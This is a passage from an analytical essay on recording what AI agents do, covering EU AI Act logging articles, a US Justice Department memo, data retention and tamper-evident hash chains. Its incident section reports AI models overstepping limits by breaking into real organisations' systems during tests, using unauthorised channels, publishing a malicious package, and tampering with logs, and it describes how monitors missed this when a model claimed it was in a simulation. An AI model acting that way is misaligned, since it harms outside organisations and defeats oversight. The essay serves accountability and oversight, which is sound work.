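Giving the log to the provider instead would stop a deployer from deleting the evidence, but the provider, unlike a camera company, may itself be to blame for the incident. The provider may also have only part of the record, because it sees the text that passes through its model but not necessarily whether the deployer's purchasing system accepted the order. Under zero data retention, it would have even less of it.

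A third-party copy protects best against deletion if the software sends each entry as it is written. If the deployer sends the log only after an incident, it can edit the log first. The third party also needs instructions that the deployer cannot change later, especially about who may see which entries and how soon. If the third party releases entries only with the deployer's consent, the deployer still controls access, just as a police department does when a cloud company stores its footage. Encryption would limit what a thief could read, but anyone with the only key could refuse access as effectively as if they held the only copy.

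A regulator's right to request logs, which the EU AI Act provides for high-risk systems, costs little and exposes less data than direct access would. But it works only if the regulator knows that something happened, and if the holder searches properly and answers on time. The NYPD's record with the complaint board and with public requests gives little reason to assume either. Direct access would be better because the regulator's own staff could search the log for a particular incident. Someone would still have to look, and there have already been incidents in which an agent's records existed but nobody read them.

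The last two arrangements work best together. The deployer would keep the full log for daily use, and a third party would hold a copy of the entries on payments, contracts and messages to outsiders. Regulators could search that copy, and people affected by an action would receive the entries about it by a fixed deadline. As in Colorado, a refusal to release entries would need a written reason and would expire. Privacy should be easier to protect in logs than in video, because a custodian can remove a single field from an entry. A supplier disputing the 5% discount, for example, would need the price change, the approval and the email, but not the agent's other work that day.

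## Legal rules on what AI agents must log

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the requirement does not apply until December 2027. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to examine companies' records of what their AI systems did, but it does not require anyone to keep such records. California has a stricter rule that applies only to police reports written with AI. None of these rules is likely to make a company log the actions of an ordinary office agent, although tax or accounting law may require the company to keep some of the same information.

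### The logging articles of the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). This is a bit like requiring every police camera to have a working record button, because the article does not itself oblige anyone to leave logging switched on. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider can close this gap by requiring logging in those instructions, but it could also make logging optional to please its customers.

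The log must be able to capture events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, or that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article lists no specific events. It ties the required level of traceability to the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider that describes a modest use for its agent may therefore be able to justify a less detailed log.

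Suppose Article 12 applied to the purchasing agent in the earlier example, whose first attempt to change a price failed a policy check. The provider could argue that the failed attempt doesn't belong in the log, because the check worked and no risk arose. An inspector could reply that a deployer needs to know if its agent keeps trying to break a rule. The inspector has the better argument, but the article's text doesn't settle the dispute.

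The Act sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match and who verified the results. If police search for 1,000 faces and get 10 matches, the log need only contain the input for those 10. An auditor could check them for false matches, but could not check the other 990 for missed matches. Privacy is a good reason for this gap, since closing it would mean storing the faces of 990 people who matched nothing.

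Article 12 does not mention tamper-evidence. A provider could satisfy its wording with a system that writes to an ordinary text file, which any administrator can edit.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires of them.

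A six-month minimum is short for harms that people discover slowly. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete the log in July. An applicant who learns in September that an agent made the decision would be too late to obtain the log. A regulator could argue that six months was not an appropriate period for a recruitment system, but the deleted log could not be recovered.

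Under Article 21, national authorities can access the logs a provider controls, but only if they make a reasoned request. An authority therefore has to learn of an incident before the logs are deleted.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act classifies an AI system mainly by what people use it for, and much less by its autonomy or the tools it can operate. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because Annex III lists its use. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and several kinds of police work.

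The logging rules apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules to these dates with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The purchasing agent probably falls outside both categories, even though it can commit its company to orders of up to €30,000. The same software would be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants. This makes sense for a law meant mostly to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, but the law leaves out many agents whose actions cost other businesses money.

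A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision. The provider makes this judgement first. An agent that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy would probably qualify. If it also moves applications that look incomplete into a folder that recruiters never open, it affects who gets a job, but the provider can still truthfully call it a sorting tool. Police departments can improve their activation rates by leaving some kinds of event out of the count. A provider that excludes its whole system from the high-risk category gains much more, because it avoids the logging duty altogether.

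General-purpose agents create another difficulty because the provider may not know how customers will use them. A deployer that turns such an agent into a recruitment system can take on the legal duties of a provider, even though it may be unable to redesign the agent's software. If the deployer did not realise it had taken on these duties, it will not have set up a suitable log.

### Unfinished standards

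Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Lawmakers cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

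In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A year later, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

The logging standard is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. If the standards bodies meet that date, providers will have about six months to adapt before the rules for Annex III uses begin, but the bodies' record so far suggests that providers may have less time.

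The draft standard has a clause on log protection, so providers may yet face some requirement against tampering, which Article 12 lacks. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can choose another method and try to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

The European draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). An earlier version, which the German engineering association VDE summarised in *EU AI Act* (2025), is much more specific than Article 12. It calls for entries on routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. After an error, the log should show the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and whether the system escalated the problem to a person. Such a log would probably include both the purchasing agent's blocked price change and the manager's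 approval.

However, the draft does not prescribe a fixed format, which could make it hard to join logs from different companies. It also lets each organisation's governance scheme determine who may read, write or delete entries. Based on VDE's description, a deployer could give itself the right to delete its logs and still comply with the draft.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes the legal position more favourably. It says regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. Auditability is also one of its ten principles for managing agents, defined as keeping an agent's decisions and actions "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after a task.

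This overstates the EU's rule, because Article 12 requires only that logging be automatic. The Chinese documents that Bengio and colleagues cite seem to come closer to complete coverage. One requires operators of large-model services to log both system and user activity, and another recommends complete audit logging for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But the quoted passages do not mention tampering either. The principle of auditability is a good standard for judging laws, but it is non-binding advice from researchers, companies and public bodies.

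### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026 US Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that use AI. These programmes are the internal arrangements by which companies try to prevent and detect crime. Blanche calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that the Justice Department in October told its staff to use under a presidential order, as Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. But the memorandum uses an existing legal definition of AI that covers many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models.

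Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did and what people did around them, including instructions they gave, choices they made and any warnings, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026). Suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

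This is a better test than Article 12 in one respect, because it depends on whether somebody can use the records. A company could store every order and email its purchasing agent produced and still fail if nobody could connect an order to the manager who approved it. Including warnings is also useful. If an employee reported in March that the agent was changing prices without approval, and the company did nothing until June, the agent's own log might not show that the company had been warned.

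The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" for companies and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). It can still influence companies because prosecutors consider a company's controls when deciding whether to bring charges. They may give credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. This is difficult without a log, so the guidance gives companies some reason to keep one.

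The strength of that reason will depend on the company. A bank that expects federal scrutiny will probably take the questions seriously. A small wholesaler may reasonably think that no federal prosecutor will ever look at its purchasing agent, and most of the mistakes such an agent makes would not be crimes. The supplier who received the wrong price gets no right to see anything.

A company also learns whether its records were good enough only after something has gone wrong. This flexibility has advantages, since a rule that suits a bank could be absurd for a firm with five employees. But according to Robinson, even if prosecutors judge a company's controls deficient, that doesn't prove criminal intent under most statutes. A company with poor records may therefore fare better than one whose excellent records prove the offence, depending on the penalties for missing records.

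Government agencies, like private companies, have a reason to record little. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that federal agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The Justice Department's question about a reliable account would be just as useful to ask about a government agency's agents as about a company's.

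### Zero data retention

Blanche names zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under zero data retention, a model provider does not store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by provider and service. Customers have good reasons to want it. A hospital or law firm, for instance, may not want confidential text kept on another company's servers, where hackers could access it or a court could order its disclosure.

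The arrangement affects only the provider's copy. The deployer can still record every prompt, tool call and result in its own systems, so zero data retention does not by itself make an agent's actions untraceable. What an investigator can find depends on both parties:

| | Provider stores prompts and outputs | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer keeps a full log | Two copies of the model's text to compare, plus the deployer's record of results | One copy, under the deployer's control |
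| Deployer keeps little | The model's text, but not necessarily proof of which actions succeeded | Mostly traces held by suppliers, banks and other outsiders |

Prosecutors are supposed to consider whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. That seems right. Zero data retention is usually easy to defend when the deployer keeps a full log, but not when the agent makes payments and the deployer logs almost nothing.

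Even under the defensible version, a deployer could delete an embarrassing entry from its log without the risk that the provider's copy would expose the deletion. For payments and contracts, keeping a copy with an independent third party would restore that check without giving the model provider a permanent archive of everything the agent read.

### Logs that nobody controls

Article 19 of the AI Act requires companies to keep only the logs "under their control", so a company with zero data retention, which stores no logs, has none to keep. The Act does require somebody to provide a high-risk system that can produce logs, but the model, the agent software and the servers may come from three different companies. It may then be unclear who controls the logs. The agent's developer might correctly say that they are on the deployer's servers, while the deployer correctly says that only the developer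 can export them in readable form.

Article 19 does not define control. If it means physical possession, a company could avoid the duty by paying a contractor to store its logs. If it includes the right to demand the logs from the contractor, the company would still have the duty. The second reading fits the purpose of the Act much better, but courts have not had to decide because the rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring every high-risk system to have, before anyone uses the system, a named party that controls the complete log.

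Without such a party, the pieces of a record can end up in many places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Suppose that the purchasing company keeps no combined log and relies on whatever its suppliers of software happen to store. The storage periods here are invented:

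| Part of the record | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's instruction | Office chat service | 30 days |
| Model's requests and replies | Model provider | Not stored |
| Manager's approval | Approval software | 90 days |
| Email to the supplier | Mail server | 2 years |
| Order | Purchasing system | 7 years |

If the supplier disputes the price after four months, an investigator will find the email and the order. These prove what the agent did, which nobody disputes. The instruction and the approval, which would show whether anyone authorised it, will have been deleted. This can happen even if nobody hides anything and each service follows its own retention policy.

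An investigator may also fail to obtain every part of the record, even if all the parts still exist. If five separate holders each hand over their part 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the investigator will get all five parts only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single combined log avoids this problem, but the whole record can then be lost at once.

### California's rule for police reports

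Some police officers now use AI to draft their reports, often from body-camera audio. SB 524, a 2025 California law, requires police agencies in the state that do this to keep the first AI draft and an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report.

This rule is narrow but practical. Suppose a draft states that a man "reached into his jacket", the officer's final report leaves the sentence out, and the footage shows the man reaching for his phone. A defence lawyer who has the draft, the final report and the footage can see that the software made a misleading statement and that the officer corrected it. If the sentence were still in the final report, the lawyer could ask why the officer didn't correct it. With only the final report, nobody could tell whether the wording came from the officer or the software.

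The rule is also easy to check because it specifies what an agency must keep. An inspector can pick 50 AI-assisted reports and ask for the 50 first drafts. For most systems, an inspector couldn't run an equivalent test under Article 12 without first arguing about which events were relevant.

It has some of the usual weaknesses. The police agency still keeps the records. An officer who copies text from a general chatbot on a personal phone may leave no trace in the agency's system, just as an officer who never turns on a body camera leaves no footage. If the officer asks the software to rewrite the report several times, the first draft and the final version may not show how the wording changed in between. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to other agents by requiring a few specific records for each kind of action, such as the approval for every payment.

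### The case against complete logs

A complete log can itself cause harm. If an agent handles email for 500 employees, a log of everything it reads is nearly a second copy of their mailboxes. The log might contain a colleague's medical news, a salary negotiation and a password sent to the IT department, and these copies remain even if an employee deletes the original messages.

Google's approach to securing agents, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, treats logs as a target for attackers that needs its own protection. Keeping logs longer gives attackers more to steal. If an agent's activity stays constant, a company that keeps three years of logs could lose six times as much log data in a single breach as one that keeps six months.

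Logs also record employees. The purchasing agent's log shows when the manager gave each instruction and how long she took to approve a change. Her employer could use it to measure how fast she works, although it introduced the log to supervise the agent. Employees who expect this may give instructions by phone instead, and the log would then lack the information an investigator needs.

The draft international logging standard addresses some of these concerns. According to VDE, it would include user identities only where privacy permits and reserve long-term storage for logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes. The AI Act also lets data protection law override the six-month minimum. US prosecutors may be harder to satisfy, and Robinson leaves open how they will view retention choices that companies made to comply with privacy laws. A company that deletes its logs to satisfy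 a European regulator may have to justify the deletion to an American one, and it would be in a much stronger position if it had recorded its reasons at the time.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storage. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a day, with 50 log entries per task and five kilobytes per entry. That is 2.5 gigabytes a day, or about 455 gigabytes in six months. At an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month, storing six months of logs would cost about $14 a month. Logging the full text the model received at each step might make the entries 20 times as large, but storage would still cost only about $270 a month. The staff time needed to protect the logs, remove personal data and answer requests for access is more expensive, and a small company might find it a real burden.

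These objections are good reasons to limit what a log contains, who can read it and how long it is kept, but poor reasons to have no record of an action. To show who authorised a payment, a log needs only the amount, the recipient, the approver and the times, not the rest of the conversation. Nor does it need a copy of an email stored on the mail server, provided that the server keeps the email for as long as the log is kept and the deployer cannot change it without detection.

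Portland requires officers to explain why they stop recording, and a logging rule could treat privacy exceptions similarly. The rule could list the fields that a deployer may leave out, such as medical details, and require the software to mark and explain each omission so that an investigator would know something was missing and why.

This works less well for agents that mainly handle confidential text. If an agent that sorts patients' messages by urgency ranks a message from someone having a heart attack last, investigators will need to know what the patient wrote and how the agent interpreted it. A log without the text would be nearly useless. The hospital could encrypt the messages, require two people to approve any access and delete them after a fixed period, but keeping them to find the hospital's mistakes would still put patients at some risk of exposure.

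## Incident reports on the logs of deployed agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, OpenAI more than a week after the break-ins and Anthropic months after. Both companies had records of what the models did. The break-ins happened during tests, but the models were working as agents and the systems they entered were real. Products already in use have had other logging problems, such as missing file names and entries that customers could see only if they paid more.

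### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In one common test, a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built them. Claude's instructions stated that there was no connection. The models then got into the real systems of three organisations. In the most damaging case, they obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

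Anthropic had a detailed transcript of every run, with the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. But it found the break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
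| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| August | Anthropic realises that its review missed some transcripts, and finds the January incident in them |

The search took about a day, but the evidence from April had been available for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Records kept by outsiders are a useful check on an agent's log, but only if someone reads them.

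Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.9⁶), and a 1% sample a 6% chance. Anthropic has since added a program that checks high-risk tests in real time. If a model tries to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

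OpenAI also had programs that check models' written reasoning for misconduct. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

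Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The people who read the logs therefore need the authority to act and a rule about when to use it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

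A long transcript can still omit basic information, such as the time of each action. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the OpenAI incident, received transcripts without these times, and METR had to estimate them.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR. After finding the January incident among them, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

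Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so software has to do nearly all the reading. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. Most deployers would not need a search that large. A company whose purchasing agent places 200 orders a week could use a simple program to check every order against its approval.

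Finding the January incident also depended on Anthropic still having the transcript in August. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU AI Act, could have deleted the transcript in July.

The second search found all four known incidents, which is a modest test of its reliability. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four were also similar, since all happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. The search is good evidence that Anthropic did not have dozens more incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence about incidents that look different.

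Software that reads transcripts can also make mistakes because of what the model wrote in them. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents it had analysed in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. New monitors that examine the reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitors treated the harm as unreal.

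Anthropic had relied too much on the same statements. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because Claude seemed to have believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each original action without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

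A transcript is therefore much better evidence of what an agent did than of why. If the purchasing agent in the earlier example writes that the manager has already approved a price, a reviewer should look for the manager's approval in the log rather than accept the agent's statement.

### Missing file names in Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. Its audit log is supposed to record which files Copilot used. But until August 2025, Copilot could use a file in an answer without recording the file's name, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes this as file access without a log entry. The more detailed account from Office 365 for IT Pros suggests that the entry existed but lacked the file's name.

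An incomplete entry can be more misleading than an obvious gap. Suppose an employee left for a competitor in June 2025, and the company wanted to know whether he had used Copilot to read its price list. The log has an entry for each time he used Copilot, but none mentions the price list. An investigator would probably clear him unless she knew about the fault, in which case she would conclude that the log could not settle the question.

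Zack Korman, a security researcher, reported the fault to Microsoft, which fixed it on 17 August. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros then tested the fix and found the file details in the log. That was only one test, but it is better evidence than an announcement from Microsoft.

Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* that Microsoft rated the fault "important" but not "critical", and gave this as its reason for not issuing a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of security flaws. He objected that the fault was so easy to trigger that it could happen by accident. Any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August might therefore have an incomplete log, even if nobody there had tried to hide anything. Heise's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already raised the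 problem at a security conference in August 2024.

A company has a good reason to keep a flaw secret while attackers can still use it, but that reason mostly disappears once the flaw is fixed. Customers could not record the missing names afterward, but if they had known about the fault, they could have stopped treating the old logs as complete and looked for other evidence. A logging rule should require vendors to tell customers about any fault that may have left gaps in their logs, including the dates affected.

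Datadog Security Labs found another gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The log was missing some changes administrators made to agents, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as recorded events. Microsoft fixed the problem, but part of it later came back. Customers could find such gaps by making a harmless change and checking whether it was logged, but they would need to repeat the test after each major update.

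### Logs that cost extra

A log can also be complete and still unavailable to the customer. In 2023, hackers broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for US government agencies. The hackers were human, not AI agents, but the case shows why access to logs matters. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence, which included a log of when someone opened individual messages, and its staff had written an automatic alert for unusual activity in that log. An agency with a cheaper licence could not see those entries, so it would have had much more trouble noticing the intrusion.

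Microsoft later made more of its logs available at no extra charge and extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. This helped customers who already had someone to read the logs. The State Department needed both the log and the alert, and customers who get the log for free still have to write or buy an alert.

Vendors have some reason to charge for logs, since storing and searching them costs money. But a vendor that does so is selling evidence about the security of its own service, and customers who can't afford it may never learn that something went wrong. The same could happen with AI agents. A small company might choose the cheapest version of a purchasing agent and discover only during a dispute that approval records come with a more expensive one. A rule that requires a log to exist would not help it. The basic price should include access to entries on payments, contracts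 and messages to outsiders, while vendors could reasonably charge more for longer storage or better search tools.

### What agent products let users see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best available survey of agent products, suggests that detailed records are far from universal. It covers 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browsers and business platforms, and is based on public information up to 31 December 2025 and corrections from the developers.

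Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed record of the tools they used. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. These twelve may include agents with an action trace, because a product can show what an agent did in one task without tracking overall usage.

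The figures could be too low. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents experimentally, and a developer might describe its logs only in documents for paying customers. For many business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual tasks. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them made substantive comments. Products may also have improved since the end of 2025.

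The ten detailed traces could also make logging look better than it is, because a trace that users can watch on screen may no longer be available six months later. For a logging duty, it would be more useful to know how many products save the trace, how long they keep it, and whether customers can export it. Buyers can ask vendors about this before signing a contract.

The index also suggests that websites' records may be of limited help in checking an agent's log. Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, so a website may be unable to tell the agent's visits from a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from.

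### Which incidents become public

Outsiders usually learn about an incident only if the company involved decides to tell them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes two cases of late disclosure. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, waited a month to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

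OpenAI has apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A company whose passwords have leaked needs to know immediately, even if nobody yet understands why the model took them. Early reports can contain mistakes. Anthropic published its findings within a week of discovering the incidents, then had to revise both the number of incidents and its explanation of them.

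Existing reporting laws leave companies a lot of discretion over what to report. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but Fischer and Presta write that no break-in so far has clearly met the legal definition of such an incident. The EU's AI Office received a report from OpenAI about Hugging Face, judged it insufficient and opened an investigation. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also has no effect if the company never reads its logs.

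For these reasons, nobody can work out from incident reports how often agents' logs fail. A company that searches all its transcripts and reports four incidents may be more careful than one that searches none and reports nothing. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, similarly does not consider the Anthropic and OpenAI disclosures, which came nine days apart, enough to establish an industry pattern. In the Anthropic case, the transcripts contained the evidence all along, so it is not an example of a log failing to capture something.

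The number of unnoticed incidents could be large. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents and logs capture 90 of them. Someone reads the relevant part of the log in 20% of those 90 cases and recognises the problem in 80% of the cases they read. Companies then disclose half of the problems found, so the public hears of about seven incidents. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much can depend on whether anyone reads the logs. If the logs captured all 100 incidents and the other percentages stayed the same, the public would hear of eight. If logs still captured only 90 but someone read the relevant part of every one, the public would hear of 36.

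Hidden incidents may also differ from the known ones, because models in tests have sometimes tried to tamper with logs or otherwise hide their actions (Greenblatt, 2026).

A deployer could measure how often its own logging and review fail by having its agents carry out 500 harmless actions, including some that break a company rule, without telling the people who review the logs. It would then count how many actions the log captured and how many violations the reviewers noticed. If the log captured all 500, its failure rate for actions of that kind would very probably be below 1%. The test would not cover kinds of actions that nobody had thought to include.

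## What tamper-evident logs can and cannot prove

Even if software records everything an agent does, someone could change the log before an investigator reads it. A tamper-evident log lets the investigator detect such a change but does not prevent it. Cryptographers developed the main techniques decades ago, and these techniques add little overhead. However, they protect an entry only once it is in the log, and police officers who defeated their body cameras usually did so before footage was stored.

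### A chain of three actions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find two files with the same hash.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly that text, but not when they signed it or whether the text is true.

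In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for three of the purchasing agent's actions, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed price from €2.40 to €2.28 | None | a41f |
| 2 | Emailed supplier, quoting €2.28 | a41f | 93c7 |
| 3 | Booked order for 12,000 units | 93c7 | 5e08 |

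Suppose someone at the company later changes the emailed quote recorded in entry 2 to €2.40. The hash of entry 2 changes to, say, d26b, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 93c7. A program that recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The editor could put d26b into entry 3, but that would change the hash of entry 3, so in a longer log every later entry would need the same repair.

The log's owner can automate the repair of an altered chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, gives speeds at which preparing and hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that rate, the owner could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under two minutes, and the forged chain would pass every check. Signing the entries doesn't help if the owner holds the private key, because the owner can sign the new versions too.

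The owner cannot do this undetected if someone else holds an earlier hash. If the company had sent the supplier the value 5e08 on the day of the order, it could not later produce an altered log with the same final hash. That hash fixes the contents of all three entries, even if the supplier has never seen the first. It does not protect entries for the agent's later actions, so the company would have to keep sending new hashes.

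A log that someone could alter unnoticed can still be good evidence against the company that kept it, since a company is very unlikely to forge entries that incriminate itself. The same log is much weaker evidence in the company's favour. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of a tool for signing agent logs, goes too far in arguing that such a log has no value as evidence.

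### Intruders who arrive later

A hacker who takes over a server at 3 p.m. may want to remove the log entries from 2:55 that show the break-in. If the log has forward integrity, the hacker cannot alter those earlier entries undetected, even with control of the machine. Bellare and Yee developed the underlying idea in work that began in the 1990s, including *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

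The server and an auditor start with the same secret key, K₁. The server uses K₁ to compute a tag for the first entry, which is a short value that nobody can compute without the key. It then hashes K₁ to get a new key, K₂, and erases K₁. It tags the second entry with K₂, hashes that to get K₃, and so on:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

If the hacker breaks in after entry 500, the server holds only K₅₀₁. The hacker can use it to forge entry 501 and any later entry, but altering entry 498 would require K₄₉₈, and nobody can run the hash function backward to get it. The auditor still has K₁ and can compute every later key to check the tags.

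*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a tamper-evident logging method that takes little computation and also stops an intruder from reading earlier entries. Like other tamper-evident methods, it protects only what the machine logged before the intruder took it over.

An intruder might also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter log that still looks valid. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can work if the system stores its old tags in readable form, because the intruder can present an old tag as the latest one. The paper's system combines the tags into a single running value and encrypts any copies it saves to disk.

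Forward integrity depends on the machine's owner being honest at the start. A deployer that set up the log itself may have kept K₁ and could then rewrite every entry. Forward integrity is therefore useful against hackers, but it isn't enough for a logging duty meant mainly to hold the deployer to account.

### Proving that one entry belongs

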